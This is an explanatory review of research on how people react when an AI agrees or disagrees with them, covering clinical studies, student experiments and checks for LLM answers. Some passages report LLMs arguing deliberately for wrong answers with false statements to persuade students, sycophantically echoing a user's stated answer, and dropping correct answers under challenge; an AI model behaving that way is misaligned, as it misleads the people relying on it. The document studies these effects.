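Rosenbacke attributes over two thirds of all errors to false confirmation, but the counts in the thesis give a lower figure. After the explanations, 47 of the 110 diagnoses were wrong, and Rosenbacke classes 29 of those (62%) as false confirmations. In six of the 29, the physician had been right at first, switched to the AI's wrong answer and then kept it, so the error began as a false conflict. Without these six, false confirmations make up 23 of the 47 errors, or about half.

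### Did the AI's agreement cause the errors?

The physicians almost never revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, but this doesn't show that the AI's agreement stopped them. Rosenbacke's study had no comparison group that reconsidered the same cases without AI. The physicians were reluctant to change their minds even when the AI disagreed with them, keeping their own diagnosis 36 times out of 51. They would probably have kept many of the 24 wrong diagnoses if they had reconsidered them without AI.

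Keeping every confirmed diagnosis was also a better policy than reversing every one, because 35 of the 59 diagnoses on which the physicians and the AI agreed were right. There were only two possible answers, so a physician who changed a confirmed diagnosis had to reject both their own judgement and the output of an algorithm that Rosenbacke had described as validated.

The physicians also had little basis for spotting the algorithm's errors. Their first diagnoses were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The explanation ranked the seven risk factors by their average influence on the algorithm's predictions. From this, a physician could learn how the algorithm worked in general, but not why it was wrong about a particular child. An LLM's worked solution gives a student more to check, because every step is about the problem they are solving.

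Rosenbacke also reanalysed a larger German study by Chanda and colleagues, in which 109 clinicians diagnosed melanoma with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. For each case, the clinicians rated their trust in the AI's explained advice from 1 to 10. When the AI had confirmed a wrong diagnosis, they changed it in 2.3% of the cases where they rated their trust above 8, and in 50% of those where they rated it below 4.

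However, low trust did not help clinicians much in telling wrong confirmed answers from right ones. In the low-trust cases, they also changed 40.5% of the correct diagnoses that the AI had confirmed. These cases were harder, and clinicians had been right only 52.6% of the time before seeing any advice. The trust ratings may also partly reflect the decisions, since a clinician who had decided that the AI was wrong would report little trust in its advice.

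### What the simulations assume

*AI and XAI second opinion* also estimates how often false confirmations would occur at different levels of accuracy. The article calls this a simulation, but it is a single multiplication:

share of false confirmations = (1 − AI accuracy) × (1 − physician accuracy)

If both are right 80% of the time, for example, the result is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4% of all diagnoses.

The formula assumes that physicians are no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong than when it is right. It also sets c, the chance that two wrong answers match, to 1, which is correct only for yes-or-no questions. The result can be treated as a share of final errors only if nobody ever notices a false confirmation.

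The independence assumption fits the averages in both datasets. In the Swedish experiment, the formula predicts false confirmations in 20% of cases, and the actual share was 22% (24 of 110). In the melanoma data, it predicts 6.6%, and Rosenbacke reports 6.7%. (Elsewhere in the thesis he gives 9%, perhaps because that figure includes diagnoses that the AI had first overturned.) But the rates varied widely between cases. Nine of 11 physicians were wrong along with the AI about child 5, but only two of 11 about child 10.

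From these calculations, the article concludes that false confirmations could plausibly reduce diagnostic accuracy by between 5% and 30%. The upper figure is hard to justify, because the lowest accuracies in the reviews the article cites, 55% for AI and 53% for physicians, give 21%. More importantly, the formula does not measure a reduction, because a physician who was wrong before consulting the AI and is still wrong afterwards has lost no accuracy. The AI's agreement causes harm only if it stops the physician from finding the error some other way. Rosenbacke acknowledges in the thesis that these errors would probably have occurred without AI, and that it is unclear whether AI makes them more common.

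The article also accepts that the rule of disagreement may be good enough if the AI is right more than 95% of the time, and current LLMs come close to that on many ordinary course problems.

### Twenty-eight pathology experts

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) later looked for signs that agreement itself influences people. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, they asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image of tissue. Pathologists routinely make such estimates because genetic tests on a tumour need a minimum share of tumour cells to work. They usually judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

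The experts first estimated the percentage in 20 images on their own. Two weeks later, they saw the same images with an AI's estimate, examples of what it had classified as tumour and normal cells, and coloured dots marking the cells it had detected. The AI was a real model that did well on about half of the images and made large errors on others. In both rounds, the experts had a ten-second timer for half of the images and rated their confidence in every estimate from 1 to 5.

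An estimate can be slightly wrong or very wrong, so the researchers could measure how far people moved toward the AI's answer. Weight on advice is the distance a person moves from their first answer toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 50% and settles on 46% has given the advice a weight of 0.6.

The analysis had two steps. Rosbach and colleagues first took the cases in which the final estimate was more than five percentage points from the true value, and in which the expert's two estimates and the AI's were all too high or all too low. They found that the closer the AI's estimate was to the expert's first one, the closer the final estimate was to the AI's. For every extra point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's. (With the differences as the paper defines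 them, this slope should be negative, so the signs in the published formula are probably inconsistent.)

This result alone is weak evidence of confirmation bias, because an expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI would end up 61% of the original distance from it, whether or not the AI had confirmed the first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues recognise that fixed weights could produce the pattern, so they added the second step.

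In that step, they kept only cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both off by more than five points. They split these cases by whether the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate. For the close cases, they also required the AI to be wrong in the same direction as the expert. They then calculated how much the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate each contributed to the final estimate.

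| | AI close to the expert's first estimate | AI far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 (standard error 0.15) | 0.47 (standard error 0.05) |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 (standard error 0.17) | 0.43 (standard error 0.06) |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

When the AI's estimate was close to the expert's, it seemed to count more than twice as much as the expert's. When the estimates were far apart, the two counted about equally. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias.

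The standard errors make that conclusion doubtful. In the close cases, the two estimates were nearly the same by design, so a regression can't easily separate their effects on the final estimate. If someone says 40%, the AI says 42% and the final answer is 41%, almost any pair of weights fits. The AI's weight in the close cases could plausibly be anything from about 0.27 to 0.93, which includes the 0.43 from the far cases. The AI's weights in the close and far cases differ by 0.17, with a standard error of roughly 0.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A more direct measure of how far people moved towards the AI also differs only slightly, averaging 0.55 in the close cases and 0.49 in the far ones.

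Another problem is that the researchers kept only cases in which the final estimate was wrong. This removed every case in which an expert started out wrong, saw an accurate AI estimate far from their own and moved close enough to it to be right. Because the AI had a large influence in those cases, leaving them out would make its weight look smaller than it was when the two estimates were far apart. The selection also makes it impossible to tell how often experts recovered from a false confirmation, because every recovery was excluded.

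In an appendix, Rosbach and colleagues repeated the first step separately for final estimates that were nearly right, moderately wrong and badly wrong, and found slopes of 0.52, 0.64 and 0.49. The pattern therefore appeared just as much when people ended up nearly right, as we would expect if they usually move about halfway towards advice.

The confidence ratings are more relevant to a student. Experts were more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their own, although every final estimate in both groups was wrong by more than five points. Agreement may have raised their confidence, or some images may have looked deceptively clear, so that the experts felt sure from the start and the AI happened to make a similar error. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group estimated the percentages twice without AI.

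### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues expected the timer to make confirmation bias worse, because people in a hurry tend to fall back on what they already believe. Instead, the slope from the first step fell from 0.65 without the timer to 0.56 with it, and the average weight on the AI's advice across all images rose from 0.49 to 0.55. Average confidence hardly changed, going from 3.65 to 3.63.

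The researchers suggest that time pressure replaced confirmation bias with automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine's answer instead of checking for oneself. A simpler explanation is that hurried experts relied more on the AI in general, whether it agreed with them or not. This would also lower the slope, because if someone moves a fixed share of the way towards the AI, the slope is the share that remains. Moving 35% of the way gives a slope of 0.65, and moving 44% gives 0.56. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that time pressure increases reliance on AI, but little evidence that it weakens confirmation bias.

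### Why agreement is convincing

Other studies have found that people prefer advice that agrees with them. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when they matched the psychologists' own judgement. In a study by Nazaretsky and colleagues, teachers were reluctant to accept AI predictions that contradicted their beliefs about their students. Both studies suggest that professional training does not remove this preference, though neither shows what a student would do.

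This preference may be rational. People often get no feedback on whether an adviser was right, so an obvious way to judge the adviser is to compare its answers with their own. Lu and Yin (2021) found that people without feedback on a machine-learning model relied on it more if it had agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people similarly use agreement to learn how much to trust other advisers.

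How well the method works depends on who uses it. The table compares how often three students' answers would match those of a weak LLM (right half the time) and a strong one (right 90% of the time). It uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculations.

| Student and problem | Matches with the weak LLM | Matches with the strong LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, ordinary problem (c = 0.42) | 47% | 81% |
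| Right 60% of the time, ordinary problem (c = 0.42) | 38% | 56% |
| Right 30% of the time, dominant misconception (c = 0.8) | 43% | 33% |

The first two students would match the strong LLM more often, so judging by agreement would lead them to trust the better LLM. The third would match the weak LLM more often. If this student never found out which answers were right, the LLM that shared the misconception would seem more reliable than the one that could have corrected it.

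Consistent with this, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that other adults agreed more with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate AI that made different kinds of errors. Some of that extra agreement doesn't come from the AI's influence, because an AI that makes the same mistakes as people will already agree with them more often. But a student sees only the agreement and may well take it as a sign that the AI is competent.

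An LLM can also agree with a wrong answer because the student mentioned it in the prompt. Arvin measured how much a stated answer sways an LLM and warns that this effect could widen the gap between students. Those who know the material tend to mention right answers and get better help, while those who know less have their misconceptions reinforced.

Confidence can mislead a student in a similar way even before the LLM answers. Koriat found that people tend to be more confident in an answer that many others would also choose. The popular answer is right on most questions, so confidence is usually a reasonable guide. But on questions that most people get wrong, those who choose the popular wrong answer tend to be more confident than those who choose the right one. Koriat explains that people weigh several considerations and feel confident if most of them support the same answer. Because people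 share much of their knowledge, the considerations that persuade one person often persuade others too.

In the circuit problem, for example, there were several reasons to choose the same wrong design, so a student could have felt quite sure of it even before an LLM agreed.

### The student who still had doubts

Rosenbacke's physicians believed that the algorithm had passed validation, whereas the Georgia Tech student knew that ChatGPT's solution contained errors. A match with their own answers would understandably reassure the physicians but not the student, though no experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of instruction directly.

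The student was right to have doubts. The warning alone did not prove the design wrong, since the errors could all have been in ChatGPT's commentary, but the exam also required a correct solution, which would have been odd if ChatGPT's component values were already right.

This still didn't show the student where to look, because two solutions with the same mistake may not differ on any line. The lowest power factor in ChatGPT's design, 0.72, didn't reveal the mistake either. It was correct for that design, and it looks poor only to someone who knows that 0.90 is possible.

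A small change to the design would have exposed the mistake. For instance, moving one cancellation point from −36 to −30 VAr and leaving the other at 60 would have cut the largest leftover from 48 to 45 VAr, which would have shown that the ends of the range were not the best places to cancel. But a student would think to try this only after suspecting the choice of cancellation points, and the matching answers gave no reason to suspect that choice more than any other.

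Students doing homework usually get no warning that the LLM is wrong. On the ordinary problems in the earlier example, 98.5% of matching answers are right, and most doubts about them will be false alarms. As an illustration, if a student abandoned matching answers at the same rates as the distrustful clinicians in the melanoma study, the student would give up about 400 right answers and only 7 or 8 wrong ones out of 1,000 matches.

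A specific doubt, such as one about a half-remembered formula or a simplifying assumption, is probably more useful than general distrust because the student knows which step to check. General doubts would be justified more often on problems with a dominant misconception, where about two thirds of matching answers are wrong in the earlier example. But if Koriat's findings hold for coursework, students who share the misconception will often feel too sure of their answer to doubt it.

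## What happens when the LLM contradicts a correct answer?

A student whose answer differs from the LLM's can err by giving up a right answer (a false conflict error, in Rosenbacke's terms) or by keeping a wrong one (a true conflict error). A habit that prevents one error makes the other more common. For example, a student who never switches to the LLM's answer never gives up a right answer, but also never accepts a correction.

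### Measuring a change of mind

When the answer is a number, the measure from the pathology experiment applies:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight is 0 if the student keeps their first answer and 1 if they adopt the LLM's. It is undefined if the two answers match, because the formula then divides by zero.

Averaging the two answers makes sense for estimates but seldom for worked problems. If a student calculated 550 Hz for the approaching siren and the LLM's solution gave 556 Hz, answering 553 would not help, because neither formula produces it. On multiple-choice questions, though, a student can shift some confidence from one option to another. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) measured the weight students gave to advice by dividing the rise in their confidence in the advised option by the largest rise possible. A student who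 goes from 30% to 65% has risen 35 of a possible 70 points, which gives a weight of 0.5.

If only the final choice counts, two rates are more useful. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets them out, following earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI's advice is wrong.
- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people drop for the AI's answer when its advice is right.

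Researchers say that someone who scores high on both self-reliance and AI reliance shows appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes this as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 0% on self-reliance and 100% on AI reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse.

Neither rate includes cases in which the student's and the LLM's answers match. This matters little on the ordinary problems in the earlier example, where only 8 in 1,000 were false confirmations. But on problems with a dominant misconception, a student could score 100% on both rates and still hand in 350 wrong answers out of 1,000. In 280 of those, the LLM would have given the same wrong answer as the student, and in the other 70, both would have been wrong in different ways.

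Calculating the rates also requires a first answer from the student. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Students Rely on AI?* that students who are still learning often don't have an answer when they turn to ChatGPT. They instead recorded, for 315 quiz conversations, whether ChatGPT was correct, whether its reply was relevant, whether the student followed it and whether the final answer was correct. This method suits ordinary classroom use, but it can't distinguish a student who gave up a correct answer from one who never had an answer.

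### Clinicians who disagreed with an AI

*Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions*, Victor Rosenbacke's (2026) bachelor's thesis in economics at Lund University, examined 4,905 decisions by dermatologists, who made diagnoses without help, with an AI's answer, and with an answer plus an explanation. That is exactly 45 decisions for each of the 109 clinicians in the German melanoma study that Rikard Rosenbacke reanalysed in the doctoral thesis discussed earlier, so the two theses probably share a dataset and are not independent evidence.

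Clinicians rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI agreed with them, whether or not it was right. When it disagreed, they often changed their minds, which made them much more accurate if the AI was right and much less accurate if it was wrong. Victor Rosenbacke concludes that disagreement, rather than correctness, drove revision. The best-performing clinicians gained more than the others from correct contradictions, but wrong ones still misled them.

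In an older web-based study of melanoma diagnosis, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, dermatologists who were wrong changed their diagnosis in 46% of cases when the AI contradicted them with the right one, and in 1% when it repeated their mistake. The 46% is their relative AI reliance, while the 1% isn't counted in either reliance rate.

Clinicians vary widely in how often they defer to an AI that disagrees with them. The Swedish physicians who judged ear infections from risk factors deferred in 15 of 51 disagreements. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who looked at images of the ear accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of 499 disagreements. This AI was far more accurate than the one the Swedish physicians used, and 379 of the 395 accepted diagnoses were right. Clinicians changed a right diagnosis to a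 wrong one in only 13 of the disagreements. When they rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final diagnosis was right 32% of the time.

### Physicians who had evidence against the AI

A student who doubts an LLM's answer can test it, for instance by trying numbers. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied whether physicians would learn from evidence that an AI was wrong. In both of their experiments, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a treatment and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

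The patients' labels made no difference to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without treatment, so the treatment had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1: "highly sensitive" | Experiment 1: "less sensitive" | Experiment 2: "highly sensitive" | Experiment 2: "less sensitive" |
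|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Because the physicians followed the labels, their results seemed to support the labels. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients in the first experiment would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them received an effective drug. A physician would see that the label made no difference only by comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

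In the second experiment, the overall recovery rate was the same for both labels, so that explanation doesn't apply. But a typical physician would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after treatment and only about 8 of the others. To discover that the drug did nothing, physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and they left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

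These physicians saw the AI's label before each decision, so they had no earlier answer of their own. They also knew nothing else about the patients, and Vinas and colleagues gave no hint that the AI might be unproven. The experiments therefore don't measure how often people abandon a right answer, but they suggest that someone who has accepted an AI's answer may collect evidence in a way that is unlikely to show it is wrong. A student who checks o1's circuit only at −36 and 60 VAr does much the same, because o1 chose the components to give zero at those two values.

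### Students who gave up right answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how often people give up correct answers. Three of their four experiments used psychology undergraduates. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an LLM and could change their answers. The researchers had told the LLM which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. Participants knew only that their "advisor" might not always be correct.

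In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last conversation was about a question on which the student had felt especially unsure (21% confidence on average), and the LLM always took the opposite side. Of the students who had been right, 82% switched to the wrong answer, while 76% of those who had been wrong switched to the right one. The conversations left the students slightly less accurate (47% right, down from 51%) but much more confident (76% on average).

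People who are that unsure might change their minds anyway, and Jones and colleagues put the rate expected by chance at about 40%. The third experiment, with 420 students, ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Here, chance would account for only about 3% of switches. After a conversation with the LLM, 42% gave up the right answer, compared with 17% of another group who saw only a one-line message naming the wrong option as correct.

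The researchers also varied whether the LLM had been right on the four earlier questions and whether students learned the correct answers as they went along.

| Earlier questions | Gave up a right answer after a conversation | Gave up a right answer after a one-line message |
|---|---|---|
| LLM always right, student learned the answers | 67% | 25% |
| LLM always wrong, student learned the answers | 21% | 6% |
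| LLM always right, student did not learn the answers | 38% | 19% |
| LLM always wrong, student did not learn the answers | 48% | 16% |

Students who found out the correct answers became wary of an LLM that had misled them. Students who were without the answers trusted a consistently wrong LLM about as much as a consistently right one. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance.

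The students in the 67% had just seen the LLM proved right four times, twice on questions they had answered wrongly with great confidence. Believing it a fifth time would have been reasonable rather than gullible. An LLM that solves nearly all of a course's problems gives students the same kind of experience, so they have similar reason to believe its occasional wrong answer.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were adults recruited online who were about 90% confident in their first answers. GPT-5 persuaded them to abandon 63% of their right answers, compared with 33% for human advisers. It also led them to correct more of their wrong answers, 78% compared with 65%.

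All of these figures come from an LLM instructed to win the argument. An LLM that has simply made a mistake has no such instructions and, as the evidence on sycophancy shows, may back down if the student objects. Even the LLM in the experiments sometimes conceded. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day 9, one doubling before the end. When the LLM had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations, presumably because a line of arithmetic refutes that answer, but most of the other wrong answers were easier to defend.

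Even without a conversation, an LLM can lead students to abandon correct answers. In the Hanoi experiment, a single written response did so for at least 14 of the 29 students who had first answered correctly.

Experiments in medical education give mixed results on whether wrong advice harms students more than right advice helps them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students interpreted images and then saw an AI's decision and a heatmap marking the areas of the image that influenced that decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong. With effects of that size, the students would become more accurate overall if the AI was right more than about 42% of the time.

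*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so they could not have used their confidence to decide when to resist the AI.

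### Confidence in oneself and trust in the LLM

Older research on advice found the opposite problem. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) described "egocentric discounting", in which people give their own estimate more weight than an adviser's, even when weighting the two more equally would make them more accurate. They suggested this happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's.

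Zhang's students gave an LLM's advice too little weight. In April 2023, 118 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, saw advice from a GPT-3.5 model, and revised their confidence in each option. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.37, but a weight of 0.61 would have produced the best results. When they gave the advised answer less than a 10% chance of being right, it was right 42% of the time.

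The students moved 37% of the way towards the advice on average, but how far they moved varied widely between questions. Zhang scored them by the squared distance between their stated confidence and the truth, so lower scores were better. They scored 0.673, but would have scored 0.588 if they had moved 37% of the way on every question. Much of the loss came from ignoring the advice entirely on some questions and following it too far on others.

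If Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is right, people might discount an LLM less than a human adviser who offers only a number, because an LLM gives reasons at length and responds to objections. The gap between 42% and 17% in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues is consistent with this. However, Zhang's students gave advice no significantly greater weight when it came with a written justification. A short justification from a 2023 model may have been less persuasive than a conversation with a newer one, or the chance to argue back may itself make people easier to persuade. No experiment here separates these two explanations.

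People who know little about a subject have less knowledge with which to question the LLM's reasons. When students in Zhang's experiment felt uncomfortable with a topic, the weight they gave to advice was about 6 percentage points higher. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a stronger pattern among 27 radiologists in a study by Dratsch and colleagues. The radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

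Similar deference appears outside medicine. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports an experiment with 359 people who could consult ChatGPT while answering reasoning questions. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Because ChatGPT was available from the start, many participants may never have formed an answer of their own.

People who are more confident in their answer are less likely to be won over by an LLM that contradicts it, especially when their answer is right. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that when people were only 50% sure, an LLM would win over almost the same share of those who were right (82%) as of those who were wrong and hearing an argument for the correct answer (83%). When people were 90% sure, the estimates fell to 60% for those who were right and 77% for those who were wrong. A plausible reason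 is that people who are confidently right often know something that contradicts the LLM's argument, more so than people who are confidently wrong.

A justification can expose a mistake only to a reader who knows enough to recognise it, which may also explain why studies of explanations disagree. In Zhang's experiment, students gave more weight to right advice than to wrong advice only if they saw a justification. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in words made no clear difference, with people rejecting wrong advice 40.0% of the time without them and 37.7% with them.

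In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people randomly assigned to receive AI advice gained more confidence in themselves than people who received none. A student who has swapped a right answer for a wrong one on an LLM's advice may therefore feel surer than before and have less reason to return to the problem.

### When deferring is reasonable

On the ordinary problems in the earlier example, the student's answer is right only 7% of the time when it differs from the LLM's, so switching to the LLM's answer is usually the better choice. The table shows how many final answers out of 1,000 are right under four policies, assuming the student never finds the right answer when both answers are wrong.

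| What the student does when the answers differ | Ordinary problems | Problems with a dominant misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the first answer | 600 | 300 |
| Always switches to the LLM's answer | 950 | 500 |
| Chooses correctly in 80% of true conflicts and 80% of false conflicts | 898 | 550 |
| Always chooses correctly | 980 | 650 |

On ordinary problems, a student who judges conflicts quite well still gets fewer answers right than one who always defers to the LLM. The LLM is right in 380 conflicts and wrong in only 30, so a student who rejects a fifth of its corrections loses 76 right answers, while resisting four fifths of its errors saves 24. A student who resists that many errors would have to accept about 94% of the corrections to do better than deferring. When the LLM is right only half the time, as in the last column, a student with the same judgement does better than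 one who always defers.

A stronger student loses more correct answers by always deferring to the LLM. Over 1,000 questions, a student who is right 90% of the time would correct 95 wrong answers by switching but give up 45 right ones.

The averages also hide questions on which students would do far worse by deferring to the LLM. About 84% of the students tested by Tufino and colleagues correctly answered the question about the drone and the boat, which GPT-5.2 always got wrong. If they had all deferred to GPT-5.2, none would have been right. GPT-5.2's average on the whole test was higher than the students', so they could not have predicted this from its overall record.

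Giving up a right answer can also harm a student's learning. The student in the drone example correctly combined two velocities at right angles, but may now conclude that the method was wrong. A homework mark for the final answer would not show that the student had understood the physics.

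## What can a student do when unsure which answer to trust?

A student who may share the LLM's mistake needs a check that could expose it. A useful check starts from the problem as the teacher set it, or from a fact the student knows independently, rather than from a step in either solution. Rechecking the arithmetic in ChatGPT's circuit design, for example, would not reveal the mistake, which was in the choice of cancellation points.

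*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), which proposes a list of checks for physics courses, borrows a distinction from professional computing. Verification means checking whether one solved the equations correctly, and validation means checking whether they were the right equations. ChatGPT's design would pass verification but fail validation.

An unsure student can work through four steps:

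1. Test the answer against the problem, using units, cases with a known answer, or an attempt to find something better. Researchers have studied how physics students use units and known cases, though not on answers that an LLM had confirmed. Trying to find something better rests on reasoning.
2. Solve the problem by another method or with a short program. This rests on reasoning.
3. Ask an LLM again in a new chat that leaves out the student's answer. Researchers have tested new chats on LLMs, but not with students.
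4. Take a specific question and a record of the work to a teacher. This rests on reasoning.

Nobody seems to have tested the four steps together. Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* that there is little evidence of how engineering students verify AI answers during a real course.

### Checks that work despite a shared error

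**Substituting back** works when the problem includes a condition that the answer must meet. A student can catch a wrong root by putting it into the original equation, even if many people found the same root. In the circuit problem, the goal was to find the smallest possible worst case, so getting zero at −36 and 60 VAr does not show that the answer is right. A student should substitute into the conditions given in the problem, not into an equation introduced while solving it.

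Checking **units** is quick and catches more errors than one might expect. *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013) found that a units check could have alerted 10% of 42 students to a mistake in one part of an exam question, and 33% of 40 students in another part. *A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration* (2019) concluded that checking units would probably be the most effective way for students to detect their errors, but that they rarely did so unprompted. All five pairs of students in its interviews could do it when asked. A units check can't reveal a missing factor of 2 or a wrong choice between two quantities of the same kind, and both circuit designs pass it.

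**Checking special and limiting cases** can catch some errors that checking units misses. The student sets a quantity to a particular value, or lets it become very large or very small, and compares the result with what they already know must happen. In the Doppler problem, a student might use the moving-listener formula, f(1 + u/v), for a moving siren. At u = 0 the formula correctly gives the original frequency, so this case doesn't reveal the error. But as the siren approaches the speed of sound, it nearly keeps pace with its own sound waves, which bunch up in front of it, and the pitch ahead should rise without limit. The wrong formula gives only twice the original frequency. This check works even if an LLM used the same formula, but only for a student who knows that the waves bunch up.

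A wrong answer can also pass a test by accident. In one task in the 2019 study, 55 students had to show that their solution had the expected dependence on distance, 1/r. Twenty-four correctly expanded their solution to show it. Another 14 had made earlier mistakes that happened to leave a pure 1/r dependence, so their wrong answers passed the test without further work.

Students seldom use special cases unless someone teaches them how. Lenz, Emigh and Gire (2018) interviewed 11 introductory physics students for *Surprise! students don't do special-case analysis when unaware of it*. None of them used the method or was familiar with it, including six from a course whose homework instructions suggested it. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 physicists for *Sensemaking of physics equations*, and the respondents considered limiting cases harder for students than units.

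**A second method** is an independent check only if it avoids the doubtful step. A student who redid the circuit with a graph instead of algebra, but still cancelled at −36 and 60, would get the same components. Solving a simpler version of the problem can reveal more. For example, the student could keep ChatGPT's inductor (36 VAr), halve the capacitor to 48 VAr and leave the switch permanently closed. The circuit then cancels a demand of 12 VAr, in the middle of the range, and leaves 48 VAr uncancelled at each end. ChatGPT's design has the same worst case, so its larger capacitor and switching rule don't improve on the simpler circuit. That should make the student suspicious of ChatGPT's design, even if they don't know the best one.

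**Running code** can replace the doubtful step with a search. A short program could try every pair of whole-number values of L and C from 0 to 100 VAr and record the largest leftover for demands from −36 to 60, using the better switch setting for each demand. It would find that L = 12 and C = 48 give the smallest worst case, 24 VAr. The program must contain only the conditions of the problem, because if the student asks the LLM to turn its own solution into code, the program may solve the same two equations and return 36 and 96.

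**Trying to beat the answer** suits any problem whose answer should be the best, largest or smallest of something. ChatGPT claimed that one "cannot do better" with its components. The student can test this by moving both cancellation points inward by 6 VAr, from −36 and 60 to −30 and 54. This requires L = 30 and C = 84, and the switch still operates at 12. The leftover is then 6 VAr at the ends and 42 in the middle, so the worst case falls from 48 to 42, which disproves the claim even if the student doesn't know the right answer.

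Repeating the move leads to the best design:

| Cancellation points (VAr) | Leftover at the ends (VAr) | Leftover in the middle (VAr) | Worst case (VAr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −36 and 60 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| −30 and 54 | 6 | 42 | 42 |
| −24 and 48 | 12 | 36 | 36 |
| −12 and 36 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| −6 and 30 | 30 | 18 | 30 |

A student can routinely change each chosen number a little, in both directions, in every problem of this kind, without first suspecting the cancellation points. One change that improves the answer is enough to prove it was not the best, but a better answer may exist even if several changes fail. In ChatGPT's design, a small change to the inductor alone moves both cancellation points the same way and leaves the worst case at 48 VAr. A student who tried only that might wrongly conclude that the design could not be improved.

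### Asking again

A student who is still unsure after these checks can ask again in the same chat, start a new chat with the same model, try another model, or consult a teacher or answer key. These options are listed from least to most useful.

A student might ask "Are you sure?" in the same chat. The question gives the LLM no new information, and models respond to it very differently. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), one model went from 131 correct answers to 132 after the question. It corrected 10 wrong answers and abandoned 9 right ones, so a change was almost as likely to be harmful as helpful. Another model fell from 133 correct answers to 67. For the older models in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy dropped by about 5% after the mildest challenge and about 12% after the most adversarial one.

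LLMs may also be worse at finding a mistake in their own output than in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) put the same errors in both places and tested 14 open models that did not reason at length before answering. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in a user's message.

That suggests pasting the solution into a new chat for review, but the benefit is uncertain. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviews in a new session found 27% of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28%. Reviewing a second time in the original session did worse, finding 23% and raising more false alarms. A new session was therefore not clearly better than a first review in the original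 one, and every method missed most of the errors.

For coursework, it is probably better to give the new chat only the problem and have the LLM solve it, so that the student's own answer can't influence the reply. The student can also ask the LLM to list its assumptions, which gives them something specific to test. Only 3 of the 20 trainee teachers in the charged-rod study by Suárez and González asked for this.

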